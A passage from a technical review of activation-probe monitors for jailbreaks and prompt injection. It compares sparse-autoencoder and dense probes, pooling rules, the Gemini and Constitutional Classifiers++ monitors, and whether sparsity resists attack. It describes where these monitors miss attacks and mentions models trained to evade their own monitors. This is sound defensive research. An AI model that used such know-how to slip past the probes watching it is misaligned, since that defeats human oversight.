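On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe classified 76.2% of held-out prompts correctly, compared with 68.3% for the dense probe. But the dense probe's AUROC on that model was 0.920, slightly better than on Llama 3.3 70B. With roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, that AUROC would normally allow an accuracy above 80% at a well-chosen threshold. The dense probe's low accuracy may therefore be due more to a threshold that worked poorly on new datasets than to a failure to tell the prompts apart. On Llama, the two kinds of probe had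 similar accuracy when they read the same layer, at 83.0% for the dense probe and 81.2% for the SAE probe.

The large drop from cross-validation is easy to understand, because six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe could therefore do well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A linear classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time from the SAE's latents and 89.1% of the time from the raw activations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if sparse codes filtered out such cues, as the overfitting hypothesis suggests.

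Fomin also measured how much individual latents depended on a single dataset. If w is a latent's weight in the full SAE probe and w₍₋ᵢ₎ its weight after training without dataset i, its retention is

r = the smallest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means the latent keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, and a negative value means its weight changes sign. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights in each model, 14 had a retention below 0.5 on Llama and 22 on Gemma. Removing the 14 from the Llama probe barely changed its AUROC, because other latents carried much the same information. Retention therefore makes it easy to list suspicious latents, but deleting them doesn't make the probe generalise.

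For evasion, the misses on each held-out dataset are more informative than the averages. At the default threshold, the dense and SAE Llama probes flagged 6.8% and 6.7% of prompts in the five harmless datasets, so comparing their misses is roughly fair.

| Held-out dataset | Type of prompt | Missed by dense probe | Missed by SAE probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 9.2% | 7.1% |
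| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 57.2% | 63.8% |
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool outputs | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 28.6% | 41.6% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 20.6% | 34.8% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 44.2% | 58.1% |

When each dataset is weighted by its number of prompts, the dense probe missed about 25% and the SAE probe about 37%. Most of the difference comes from LLMail and Mosscap because they contain most of the prompts.

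AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but each probe missed more than half of one and less than a tenth of the other. Misses like these cluster by style and source. An adversary who finds by chance a style the probe doesn't recognise can keep using it, even without knowing a monitor exists. Some of the missed prompts may not count as evasions, because Fomin did not test whether the model would have complied with them.

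Running both probes and flagging a prompt when either one detects an attack could remove some of these gaps. On Llama 3.3 70B, a dense probe at a middle layer caught only 28.7% of the InjecAgent attacks, while an SAE probe at the same layer caught all of them. The benefit depends on how often the two probes miss the same attacks. On Mosscap, for example, the two Llama 3.1 8B probes together would miss between 0% and 20.6% of the attacks, and they could flag up to 13.5% of the harmless prompts unless the operator raised both thresholds.

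## Nonlinear and attention-based probes

In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAE probes lost more than half of their wins once the dense probes could pool with attention. An operator can make a dense probe more elaborate by adding hidden layers between the activation and the score, or by changing how the scores of individual tokens combine into one. Researchers often make both changes at once, which hides the contribution of each, but each is possible without the other. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attention probe without hidden layers. The probe learns a weight for each token, averages the activations with those weights and passes the average to a linear classifier.

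### Four ways to pool

Suppose a text has n tokens and the probe gives token j the score s_j. Mean pooling takes the average:

S = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running value and updates it at every token:

E_j = α s_j + (1 − α) E_{j−1}, starting from E_0 = 0

The text's score S is the highest value that E reaches. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the newest token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. An attention probe computes its weights from the text:

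a_j = exp(q·y_j) / Σ_i exp(q·y_i)

S = Σ_j a_j (v·y_j)

Here y_j is the activation of token j, or the output of any hidden layers applied to it. Training learns both q, which sets the weights, and v, which sets the scores. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results. Maximum pooling drops the weights and keeps only the highest score:

S = max_j (v·y_j)

In an invented example, a text has 100 tokens. Five consecutive tokens describe an attack and score 6 each, and the other 95 score −1 each. The monitor flags any text with a score above 0. In the attention probe, q·y_j is 4 on every token that scores 6 and 0 on the others, so each attack token gets about 55 times the weight of an ordinary one.

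| Pooling | Attack in 100 tokens | Same attack in 10,000 tokens | 100 harmless tokens, one stray score of 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | −0.65 | −1.00 | −0.93 |
| Attention | 4.19 | −0.81 | 1.49 |
| EMA | 5.78 | 5.78 | 2.50 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The mean misses the attack even in the short text, because the average score, (5 × 6 − 95) / 100, is below zero. Attention catches the attack in the short text but misses it among 10,000 tokens, where the ordinary tokens together outweigh the five that matter. The EMA and the maximum catch it at any length, but a single stray high score in a harmless text also triggers a false alarm.

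Stray high scores cause more false positives as texts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, maximum pooling wrongly flags 0.02% of harmless 200-token texts and about 59% of harmless 900,000-token texts.

Learned attention weights do not always improve on a plain mean over tokens. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared the two on models' replies and found them about equally accurate when the probes read ordinary activations. Perhaps most tokens of a harmful reply carry some evidence of harm, so picking out a few would add little. When the probes read each activation's angles to 600 reference points, attention did worse than the mean, especially on long replies.

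Pooling also affects how easily a model can learn to evade a probe. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to evade their own monitors. Mean-pooled probes were highly vulnerable, while max-pooled and attention probes largely resisted evasion.

### The Gemini comparison

Kramár and colleagues compared several pooling rules on one task, detecting requests for cyberattack help in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test included kinds of text that were not in the probes' training data.

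| Kind of text | Used for training | Used to choose the threshold | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions and conversations, multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, known jailbreaks, story rewrites | No | No | Yes |

In the weighted error that sets the threshold, a false alarm on ordinary prompts has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security text 2. Because the data for choosing the threshold contained no harmless security texts, the rule amounts to minimising

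(50 × false positive rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × false negative rate on short attacks) / 55

A threshold can do well by this formula and still flag most harmless conversations about security.

For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. The table shows how seven of these probes performed on 17,108 prompts with known jailbreaks, 431 attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and a set of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. "Windows" means the probe takes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

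| Hidden layers | Pooling in training | Pooling in use | Jailbreaks missed | Rewrites missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No | Mean | Mean | 70.5% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| No | Mean | EMA | 3.0% | 14.2% | 75.4% |
| Yes | Attention | Attention | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.3% |
| Yes | Attention | Maximum | 0.8% | 3.9% | 70.5% |
| Yes | Maximum | Maximum | 5.2% | 44.8% | 3.3% |
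| Yes | Windows | Windows | 2.4% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Yes | Windows | Maximum | 3.6% | 23.0% | 11.5% |

The percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/61, so the set probably contained 61 conversations. The difference between 2 and 46 flagged conversations is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 2 and 7 could be.

### Pooling, nonlinearity or threshold?

The two linear probes are trained in the same way and differ only in how they pool at inference and in the threshold set for each pooling method. Each flagged about 1% of ordinary coding prompts, but the EMA cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 70.5% to 3.0%, close to the attention probe's 2.4%. Pooling can therefore account for nearly all of the improvement on known jailbreaks, and a probe needs no hidden layers to achieve it.

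Results on long prompts follow the pattern of the invented example. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, nearly as many as the mean-pooled linear probe, while the EMA probe missed 2%. Training an attention probe on long texts as well cut its miss rate to 1% but made training 22 times as expensive. The window probe missed 3% without training on long texts, and it flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, compared with 13.6% for the EMA probe.

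It is harder to tell what hidden layers contribute. All the attention and maximum probes in the table pass each activation through two layers of 100 units before pooling, and the main results include no mean-pooled probe with the same layers. In a side experiment on public datasets, where training and test texts came from the same source, the attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on a task about everyday moral judgements, compared with 0.86 in Kantamneni and colleagues' earlier work. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the probe's hidden layers may explain the gap, but that would show a gain in accuracy only on data similar to the training data.

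The EMA probe's false alarms on security conversations likely come from a mismatch between training and use. A probe trained on averages can give a few tokens of a harmless text high scores without penalty, as long as the average stays low, and those tokens raise the alarm once the operator takes the peak. A lack of hidden layers does not explain the false alarms, because the probe trained with attention and used with a maximum has hidden layers and still flagged 70.5% of the same conversations. A probe with the same layers but maximum pooling in both training and use flagged only 3.3%. Switching the window probe to a maximum left its false alarms on these conversations unchanged, which fits the mismatch explanation because an average over ten tokens is already close to a peak.

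Much of the probes' apparent resistance to the story rewrites comes from this tendency to flag anything about security. The two probes that missed the fewest rewrites also flagged the most harmless conversations. Some designs balanced the two errors better. The window probe with a maximum missed about half as many rewrites as the plain window probe at the same false positive rate on conversations, although its results varied much more between training runs. A probe designed by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search, missed 27.6% of rewrites and flagged 6.6% of conversations, but it also missed 11.3% of known jailbreaks.

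Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with a weight of 1 instead of 5 on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds.

| Probe | Rewrites missed, weight 5 | Rewrites missed, weight 1 | Conversations flagged, weight 5 | Conversations flagged, weight 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, mean | 47.6% | 83.1% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Linear, EMA | 14.2% | 26.9% | 75.4% | 67.2% |
| Attention | 43.4% | 47.6% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
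| Attention, maximum in use | 3.9% | 41.5% | 70.5% | 24.6% |

With the stricter weighting, the probe that had missed almost no rewrites missed 41.5% of them. That was nearly as many as the ordinary attention probe missed, and it still raised more false alarms than that probe. The new weights may also have changed which of the 100 training runs was selected, so the threshold may not explain the whole change. The EMA probe still did better on rewrites, but it also still flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations. Sixty-one conversations are too few to set every threshold for the same false positive rate, since each flagged conversation raises the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

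None of these figures measures how well a probe resists an adversary who targets it specifically. After an automated search improved the general instruction for writing the stories, 26% of them both passed the monitor and drew a harmful answer, up from 20%. But nobody optimised the stories separately against each probe in the table, and Kramár and colleagues claim little protection against adaptive attacks. They also did not test an SAE probe. A max-pooled one would face the same trade-off between diluted evidence and stray scores.

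### What a final-token probe misses

The simplest alternative to pooling is to read only the last token of the prompt and assume the language model has gathered the relevant information there. David and colleagues found that typing errors near the end of a message can disturb such a probe. A jailbreak can also disturb it, even without typing errors. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained final-token probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, then put new harmful requests inside known jailbreak templates.

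| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped requests caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions that sound dangerous. The probes flagged between a quarter and a third of them, and lowering the threshold to catch more wrapped requests would raise this already high false-positive rate.

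The probes may have been too small. They first compress the activation to 64 numbers, and a larger layer might keep what the jailbreak changes. Doda widened the layer in steps to 1,024, but this did not reliably help. The share of wrapped requests caught rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%, with ups and downs in between) and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo. This is weaker evidence about nonlinearity, because Doda describes the readout as linear. If it is linear throughout, its score depends on a single direction at any width, so a narrower layer can express everything a wider one can.

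The activations suggest a different problem, which is that missed jailbreaks differ from harmless prompts mainly in ways the probes barely register. Doda took the direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average missed jailbreak and found that 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length lay within the 64 dimensions that each probe reads. A random direction would have about 1.6% there, since these models' activations have 4,096 dimensions. The training data contained no jailbreaks, so training did little to make the probes sensitive to these differences.

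Doda then applied the same probes at earlier tokens. In 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, the original request appeared word for word inside the template, and in all 279 the probe gave a high score somewhere on the request. On Llama, the peak score there averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174. A high mid-prompt score is weak evidence by itself that the probe detected the request and then lost the signal, because the peak score on harmless XSTest prompts also averaged 0.998. A monitor that took the maximum over all tokens flagged 100% of the jailbreaks and 100% of the harmless prompts. These probes were trained only on last tokens, so maximum pooling again used them in a way they were not trained for.

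A model trained on whole sequences did much better. Doda fitted one hidden Markov model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones, then checked which fitted a new prompt better. A hidden Markov model describes how a sequence moves between a few unobserved states. This method caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts. It recovered 652 of the 696 misses without any jailbreaks in its training data. But Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool and leaves adaptive attacks and length-matched jailbreaks to future work.

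There is also a theoretical limit on what a more expressive probe can learn. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers harmful behaviour whose trigger is close to a pseudorandom function, a fixed rule whose outputs no efficient method can distinguish from coin flips. A nonlinear probe could memorise the training examples but would do no better than guessing on new inputs, because predicting the trigger would mean distinguishing those outputs from coin flips. The result covers the worst case. A nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails if the trigger is simpler, and ordinary requests for help with an intrusion share vocabulary and purpose that a probe can learn from examples.

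A monitor can also wait until the model has begun to answer. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, reported detection rates for a linear probe that reads the first tokens of the reply. In a November 2026 revision, he states that errors in the evaluation code leave those results unsupported, so they are no evidence for or against the method. The revision keeps the theoretical point that a defence that checks only whether one layer's activation resembles a harmless reference cannot detect an attack whose activation falls within that reference. This applies to both linear and nonlinear checks, but it does not show how easy it is to write text that produces such an activation.

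### A linear probe over every layer

Anthropic chose a linear probe with a much larger input. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe monitors for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe joins the activations of all L layers at token t into one long vector, so its score is

z_t = w_1·h_t,1 + w_2·h_t,2 + … + w_L·h_t,L + b

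The probe scores the conversation while the model is writing, and the system can stop the reply as soon as the score is too high. During training, each score is the average over the last 16 tokens, so a single odd token cannot trigger an alarm. In deployment, the system uses an exponential moving average instead because it takes less memory.

Training has to deal with labels that apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may open with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turn harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at token t by

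exp(z̄_t) / Σ_i exp(z̄_i)

where z̄_t is the smoothed score. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can treat the opening as harmless in both conversations. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, which is appropriate when a single flag ends the reply. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the success rate of attacks, and the two together lowered it most.

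The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of a model. Every monitor had a threshold that flagged 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers missed more. Two separate language models, fine-tuned to monitor the text of the conversation, served as comparisons. The probe beat the smaller one and almost matched the larger, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, while using a negligible fraction of the compute.

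This result shares two limits with the Gemini comparison. The attacks already existed, so the probe was tested on transferred attacks. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did, although the monitors had equal false positive rates on ordinary conversations.

The probe and the text classifiers also made somewhat different mistakes. Averaging the probe's score with that of the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the two text classifiers. In the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe reads every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. The decision then rests on

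0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a trial on real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could break it. Participants had access to the guarded model and could try again after a failure, so this was a much more demanding test than a fixed set of jailbreaks. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nobody found a way to get all eight answered.

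The result applies to the combined system, because the test did not include the probe alone. An attack that lowered the probe's score would still have had to get past the text classifier if the conversation reached the second stage. The test also does not establish that adding the probe made the system harder to break. An earlier two-stage system without a probe, guarding Claude Opus 4, had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the system with the probe used about an eighth as much.

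The reward programme may also miss attacks that a more determined adversary would find. It produced no attack that got all eight questions answered under the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme found such attacks with considerable effort and automated tools.

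## Whether sparsity itself gives robustness

An SAE probe could be less accurate than a dense probe and still be harder to evade if sparse codes resist deliberate attack. Several results suggest they do, but most come from image classifiers or from experiments that change the language model itself. Their relevance to a monitor therefore depends on what was sparse and whether anyone attacked it.

### A certificate for sparse projections

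A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's decision. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, derived certificates for classifiers that first compress an image. If x is the list of pixel values, the compression computes z = Wx, where each row of W holds one set of weights on the pixels. A linear classifier then computes the score v·z + b. The classifier's overall weights on the pixels are therefore

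u = Wᵀv

Suppose an adversary can change each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging change shifts every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction its weight makes worse, so the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ||u||₁. If the limit applies to the total length of the change instead, the score moves by at most ε times the ordinary length ||u||₂. The decision is safe as long as

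ε < |score| / ||u||₁ (limit per pixel)

ε < |score| / ||u||₂ (limit on total length)

The second bound is the margin of a dense linear probe, with pixels in place of activation coordinates.

Steunou and colleagues argue that setting most of W to zero shrinks both norms. Their method, sparse principal component analysis, gives every row of W a length of 1. A row that spreads its weight evenly over all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit has weights that add up to 28, compared with about 6.2 for a row that uses only 39 pixels, about the 5% kept in their experiments. Under a limit per pixel, the adversary therefore needs changes 4.5 times as large to shift the sparse row's output by the same amount.

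But both rows have length 1, so the second bound may not improve. It could even get worse, because the rows of sparse principal component analysis can overlap and reinforce each other, while those of the ordinary version are at right angles. Both bounds also depend on the score, and the researchers note that sparsity does not guarantee a larger score.

The experiments used small nonlinear networks on top of the projection. On handwritten digits, the sparse version stayed above 95% accuracy under a simple attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1, while the ordinary version fell below 80%. When the attack was instead limited by the total length of the change, the two versions did about equally well on digits for small changes, but the sparse one had a clearer advantage in telling airplanes from frogs in photos.

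### Sparse weights and sparse codes

Most weights in those classifiers are zero, so each component ignores most pixels. An SAE's code is sparse instead, meaning that most latents are off for any given token. SAE training doesn't push the weights in an encoder row towards zero, so a latent generally responds to every coordinate of the activation.

While the set of active latents stays the same, a linear SAE probe has the direction u = Σ v_i e_i, summed over those latents. With 64 active latents, u is a sum of 64 dense rows, so it is normally dense too. The probe's margin is its score divided by the length of u, and the 131,000 inactive latents do not make u shorter.

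The per-pixel limit has no good counterpart for activations either. It makes sense for images because a change of 0.1 in each pixel may be hard to see. But a reader of a prompt sees words, and a single typo can move an activation vector by most of its own length, across many coordinates. The Euclidean length of the change is a more natural measure for activations, and sparse weights give no guaranteed gain in robustness when that length is what's limited. The results for linear digit classifiers in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* already suggested this.

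### Tolerance of wrong labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Interpretability* that SAE features also help classifiers cope with mislabelled training data. They fitted a TopK SAE to the output of a small image network trained without labels, then trained linear classifiers on either the original features or the SAE's latents. They replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones and tested on correctly labelled images. The table shows accuracy on two datasets with 100 classes each.

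| Wrong training labels | CIFAR-100, original features | CIFAR-100, SAE latents | ImageNet-100, original features | ImageNet-100, SAE latents |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 54.5% | 54.4% | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 49.9% | 51.3% | 56.4% | 59.7% |
| 90% | 35.7% | 39.1% | 34.4% | 45.9% |

Even when 90% of the labels are wrong, the correct label is still about eleven times as common as any particular wrong one, so it can still be learned. The SAE latents gained 3.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.5 on ImageNet-100 at that noise level, but were slightly worse with clean labels.

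The researchers explain the gain with a small model in which a single number either tracks one concept, x₁, or mixes two, x₁ − x₂. The mixed number separates the two classes better when the labels are clean, but its advantage shrinks as more labels are wrong, and it is no better than the single-concept number once at least a quarter of them are.

Wrong labels randomly corrupt a monitor's training data and leave the test images unchanged, whereas someone evading the monitor leaves its training alone and chooses the input. SAE latents also held up better when the researchers added random noise to the test images, which is a little closer to evasion. But random noise mostly moves an activation in directions that a probe ignores, whereas an adversary looks for the direction that lowers the score. The benefit is also less certain for language models, because Kantamneni and colleagues found no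 average gain under label noise, while Goodfire found one.

### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

A different argument concerns why neural networks can be fooled at all. A network often seems to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. Write f_i for the direction that represents concept i. With more concepts than dimensions, these directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating concept i by an amount a_i also seems to activate concept j by

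a_i (f_i·f_j)

Ordinary text or images contain only a few concepts at a time, so this interference stays small, and the network can learn thresholds that suppress it. But an adversary can slightly activate many unrelated concepts at once. If 100 of them each overlap with the target by 0.05 and each rises by 0.1, the target seems to rise by 0.5, though each concept contributes only 0.005.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether this interference explains adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. They trained toy networks to compress 100 known features into 20 numbers and then recover them. When the features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same space and became easier to fool, apart from a dip where pairs of features settled into opposite directions. Making the networks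 more robust by training them on attacked inputs also reduced superposition. The average interference between features was twice as high in ordinary networks as in these more robust ones.

The evidence from a real network is weaker. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, some of them hardened against attack. At the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the hardened versions better, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not show that reducing it makes the network harder to fool. They also did not determine how much of the effect has other causes.

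If the hypothesis is right, a model with less superposition should be harder to attack. But attaching an SAE to a finished model doesn't reduce the model's superposition. The SAE and a dense probe read the same activation vector h, and each latent still responds to e_i·h, the dot product of its encoder row with h, including any interference. The SAE's encoder rows must also overlap, because 131,000 directions can't all be orthogonal in 3,584 dimensions. The SAE's thresholds suppress small, scattered interference, but an adversary can coordinate the contributions so that they add up.

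The number of active latents could help an operator detect attacks. In the last part of ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average from 126 to 351. But a weaker attack raised it only to 128, so the count is not a dependable warning sign. The experiment also didn't test attacks designed to fool the classifier while keeping the count low. With TopK, the count can't rise because it is fixed in advance.

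### Putting the SAE inside the model

In the experiments described so far, the SAE only reads the activation. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) instead replaced the activation h at one middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, so the later layers received only what the latents could represent. They did not change the model's weights.

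They tried two automated attacks on harmful requests, one that uses the model's gradients (how much each small change to an input affects the result) and one that doesn't. Across six open models, the median success rate of the first attack fell from 55.0% on the original models to 19.05% on the versions with an SAE, and that of the second fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

The paper describes this comparison in two incompatible ways. According to the results table, each attack was made for the model it was tested on, which would make the attacks on the SAE versions adaptive. According to a figure caption, however, attacks made for the original models were transferred to the SAE versions, which is a much easier test to pass. The individual results in the appendix favour the table. For the second attack, the medians of the adapted attacks are 19.35% and 9.7%, exactly the published figures. For the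 first, they are 53.2% and 20.0%, close to the published figures, while the transferred attacks have a median of about 14%.

The appendix also shows how much the type of test matters. These are the success rates of the gradient-based attack and of plain harmful requests.

| Model | Original, attacked | SAE version, plain request | SAE version, transferred attack | SAE version, adapted attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
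| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On Gemma 2 9B, the transferred attack succeeded 9.2% of the time and the adapted attack 38.1%, so testing only the transferred attack would have understated the attack success rate about fourfold. On the two Llama models, the adapted attack did worse than the transferred one, and on Llama 3.1 8B it also did worse than a plain request. An adversary who knows the system could use the transferred attack or the plain request instead. The adapted attack's low success rates on Llama therefore show that it failed to find successful inputs that already existed.

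If the adversary uses whichever of the three methods works best on each model, the median success rate on the SAE versions is 25%, still less than half the rate on the originals. Some protection therefore remains against the attacks tried, but an adversary who put in more effort might reduce it further. In a smaller test on 50 requests, Saiyed and colleagues tripled the length of the attack runs. Attacks made for the SAE version of Llama then succeeded on the original model 64% of the time, up from 24%, which suggests that the shorter runs had stopped well before the attack reached full strength.

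The results also depended on the grader. On 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts, the SAE reduced harmful answers from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic grader. Another grader's scores showed a drop from 44.8% to 41.4%, which was within the range of uncertainty. A third check, which only detected refusals, showed no meaningful difference.

### Does protection increase with sparsity?

Saiyed and colleagues also varied the number of active latents in Gemma 2 9B while keeping the layer fixed. The last column below is their main evidence that sparsity protects the model. Attacks made for the original model succeeded on it 77.3% of the time.

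| Average active latents | Made for the SAE version, tried on the original | Made for the original, tried on the SAE version |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 | 26.0% | 0.9% |
| 36 | 18.1% | 3.2% |
| 68 | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 138 | 35.8% | 15.6% |
| 310 | 43.8% | 21.2% |

The success rate of transferred attacks rose from 0.9% to 21.2% as the number of active latents rose from 11 to 310. This may be due to reconstruction quality rather than sparsity itself. An SAE with 310 active latents reconstructs the activation more faithfully, so the altered model behaves more like the original, and an attack made for one should work better on the other. That would also explain why transfer in the opposite direction mostly increased. If so, the success rates in the table reflect how different the two models are, and other changes that altered the model by a similar amount might stop transferred attacks too. To separate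 the two explanations, researchers would have to run adapted attacks at each level of sparsity.

A model whose activations pass through only 11 latents may also be worse at answering any request. Saiyed and colleagues judge side effects mainly by how often the altered model answers plain harmful requests, and a less competent model could pass that check. The SAE's protection also varied greatly by layer. Near the end of Gemma 2 9B, 51.4% of transferred attacks succeeded, and at one late layer of Qwen2.5-7B the SAE gave no protection.

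### A bottleneck and a monitor

Even if inserting an SAE protects a model, reading the same SAE's latents may not make a good monitor. When the SAE is inserted, the later layers receive only the reconstruction ĥ, so an attack that relies on information in the reconstruction error ε stops working. When the SAE only feeds a monitor, the later layers still receive all of h, so an adversary can try to keep the harmful behaviour going through ε, which the monitor doesn't read.

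The attacker's task also differs, because evading a monitor requires a low score as well as a harmful answer, while an attack on the inserted SAE needs only the harmful answer. If an attack changes the activation so that the model complies, and one of the watched latents happens to stay off, the monitor has failed, whether or not the same attack would have worked through the SAE bottleneck.

An operator could combine the two by inserting the SAE and monitoring its latents. Everything the later layers receive from that activation would then pass through those latents, so an adversary could no longer hide information in ε. But the adversary might still get the same answer through latents the monitor doesn't use. Every user would also get the altered model's answers, including its mistakes. Saiyed and colleagues did not attach a monitor, so their results don't show how well this combination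 would work.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (February 2026) used SAEs to defend against jailbreaks. They compared the latents on a harmful request with and without a jailbreak, picked those that changed most consistently, and shifted them back while the model was running. On four models and thirteen jailbreaks, this gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than the same kind of shift applied to the dense activation. One of the thirteen was an automated attack that revises its prompt after seeing the model's replies.

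The gain came from choosing a good direction. The method adds the reconstruction error back after changing the latents, so nothing is lost. If Δ holds the shifts to the chosen latents (and zeros elsewhere) and α sets their strength, the new activation is

W_dec (z + αΔ) + b_dec + ε = h + α W_dec Δ

The last term is the same for every token, so the defence can run without the SAE by adding one fixed dense vector, as Assogba and colleagues point out. An SAE might likewise help an operator find a good direction for a dense probe, but the finished probe would have an ordinary linear margin, with no extra protection from the sparse code.

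### The history of k-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) had already proposed TopK's rule, which keeps only the k largest values, as a defence for image classifiers. It replaced ReLU with this rule throughout the network. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept, making the output jump. The researchers wanted these jumps to make the network's gradients useless to attackers, who usually follow gradients to find a damaging change to the input.

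The results looked good. The table gives the accuracy of networks that kept the top 10% of values, both without an attack and under the most damaging of several attacks. "Hardened" networks were also trained on attacked images.

| Images and training | No attack, ReLU | No attack, k-winners | Attacked, ReLU | Attacked, k-winners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small photos, ordinary | 92.9% | 89.3% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
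| Small photos, hardened | 83.5% | 78.9% | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| House numbers, ordinary | 95.1% | 92.6% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| House numbers, hardened | 84.2% | 79.9% | 42.7% | 56.9% |

A year later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the thirteen defences that NIST cites as a warning about weak tests, including this one. Under attacks adapted to each defence, all thirteen were substantially less robust than their developers had claimed, even though almost all of the developers had already run attacks they considered adaptive.

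A change to a probe can make its gradients useless without making the probe more robust. For example, suppose a dense probe flags an activation when its score, w·h + b, is above zero. Rounding the score up to the next whole number doesn't change whether it is above zero, so the rounded probe makes the same decision on every activation and has the same margin. But the rounded score is constant except where it jumps between whole numbers, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate which way to move. An attack that follows gradients would succeed on the original probe and fail on the rounded one, even though the same inputs evade both and a different search can still find them.

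The same caution applies to TopK and JumpReLU monitors, whose scores also jump, but less clearly to the inserted SAEs. Saiyed and colleagues argue that the protection from these SAEs isn't due to hidden gradients, because the attacker could compute gradients through the SAE. But a gradient that can be computed may still guide the attack poorly, and the attack did make slower progress with the SAE in place. Results from the gradient-free attack support their claim better, because its median success also fell by half.

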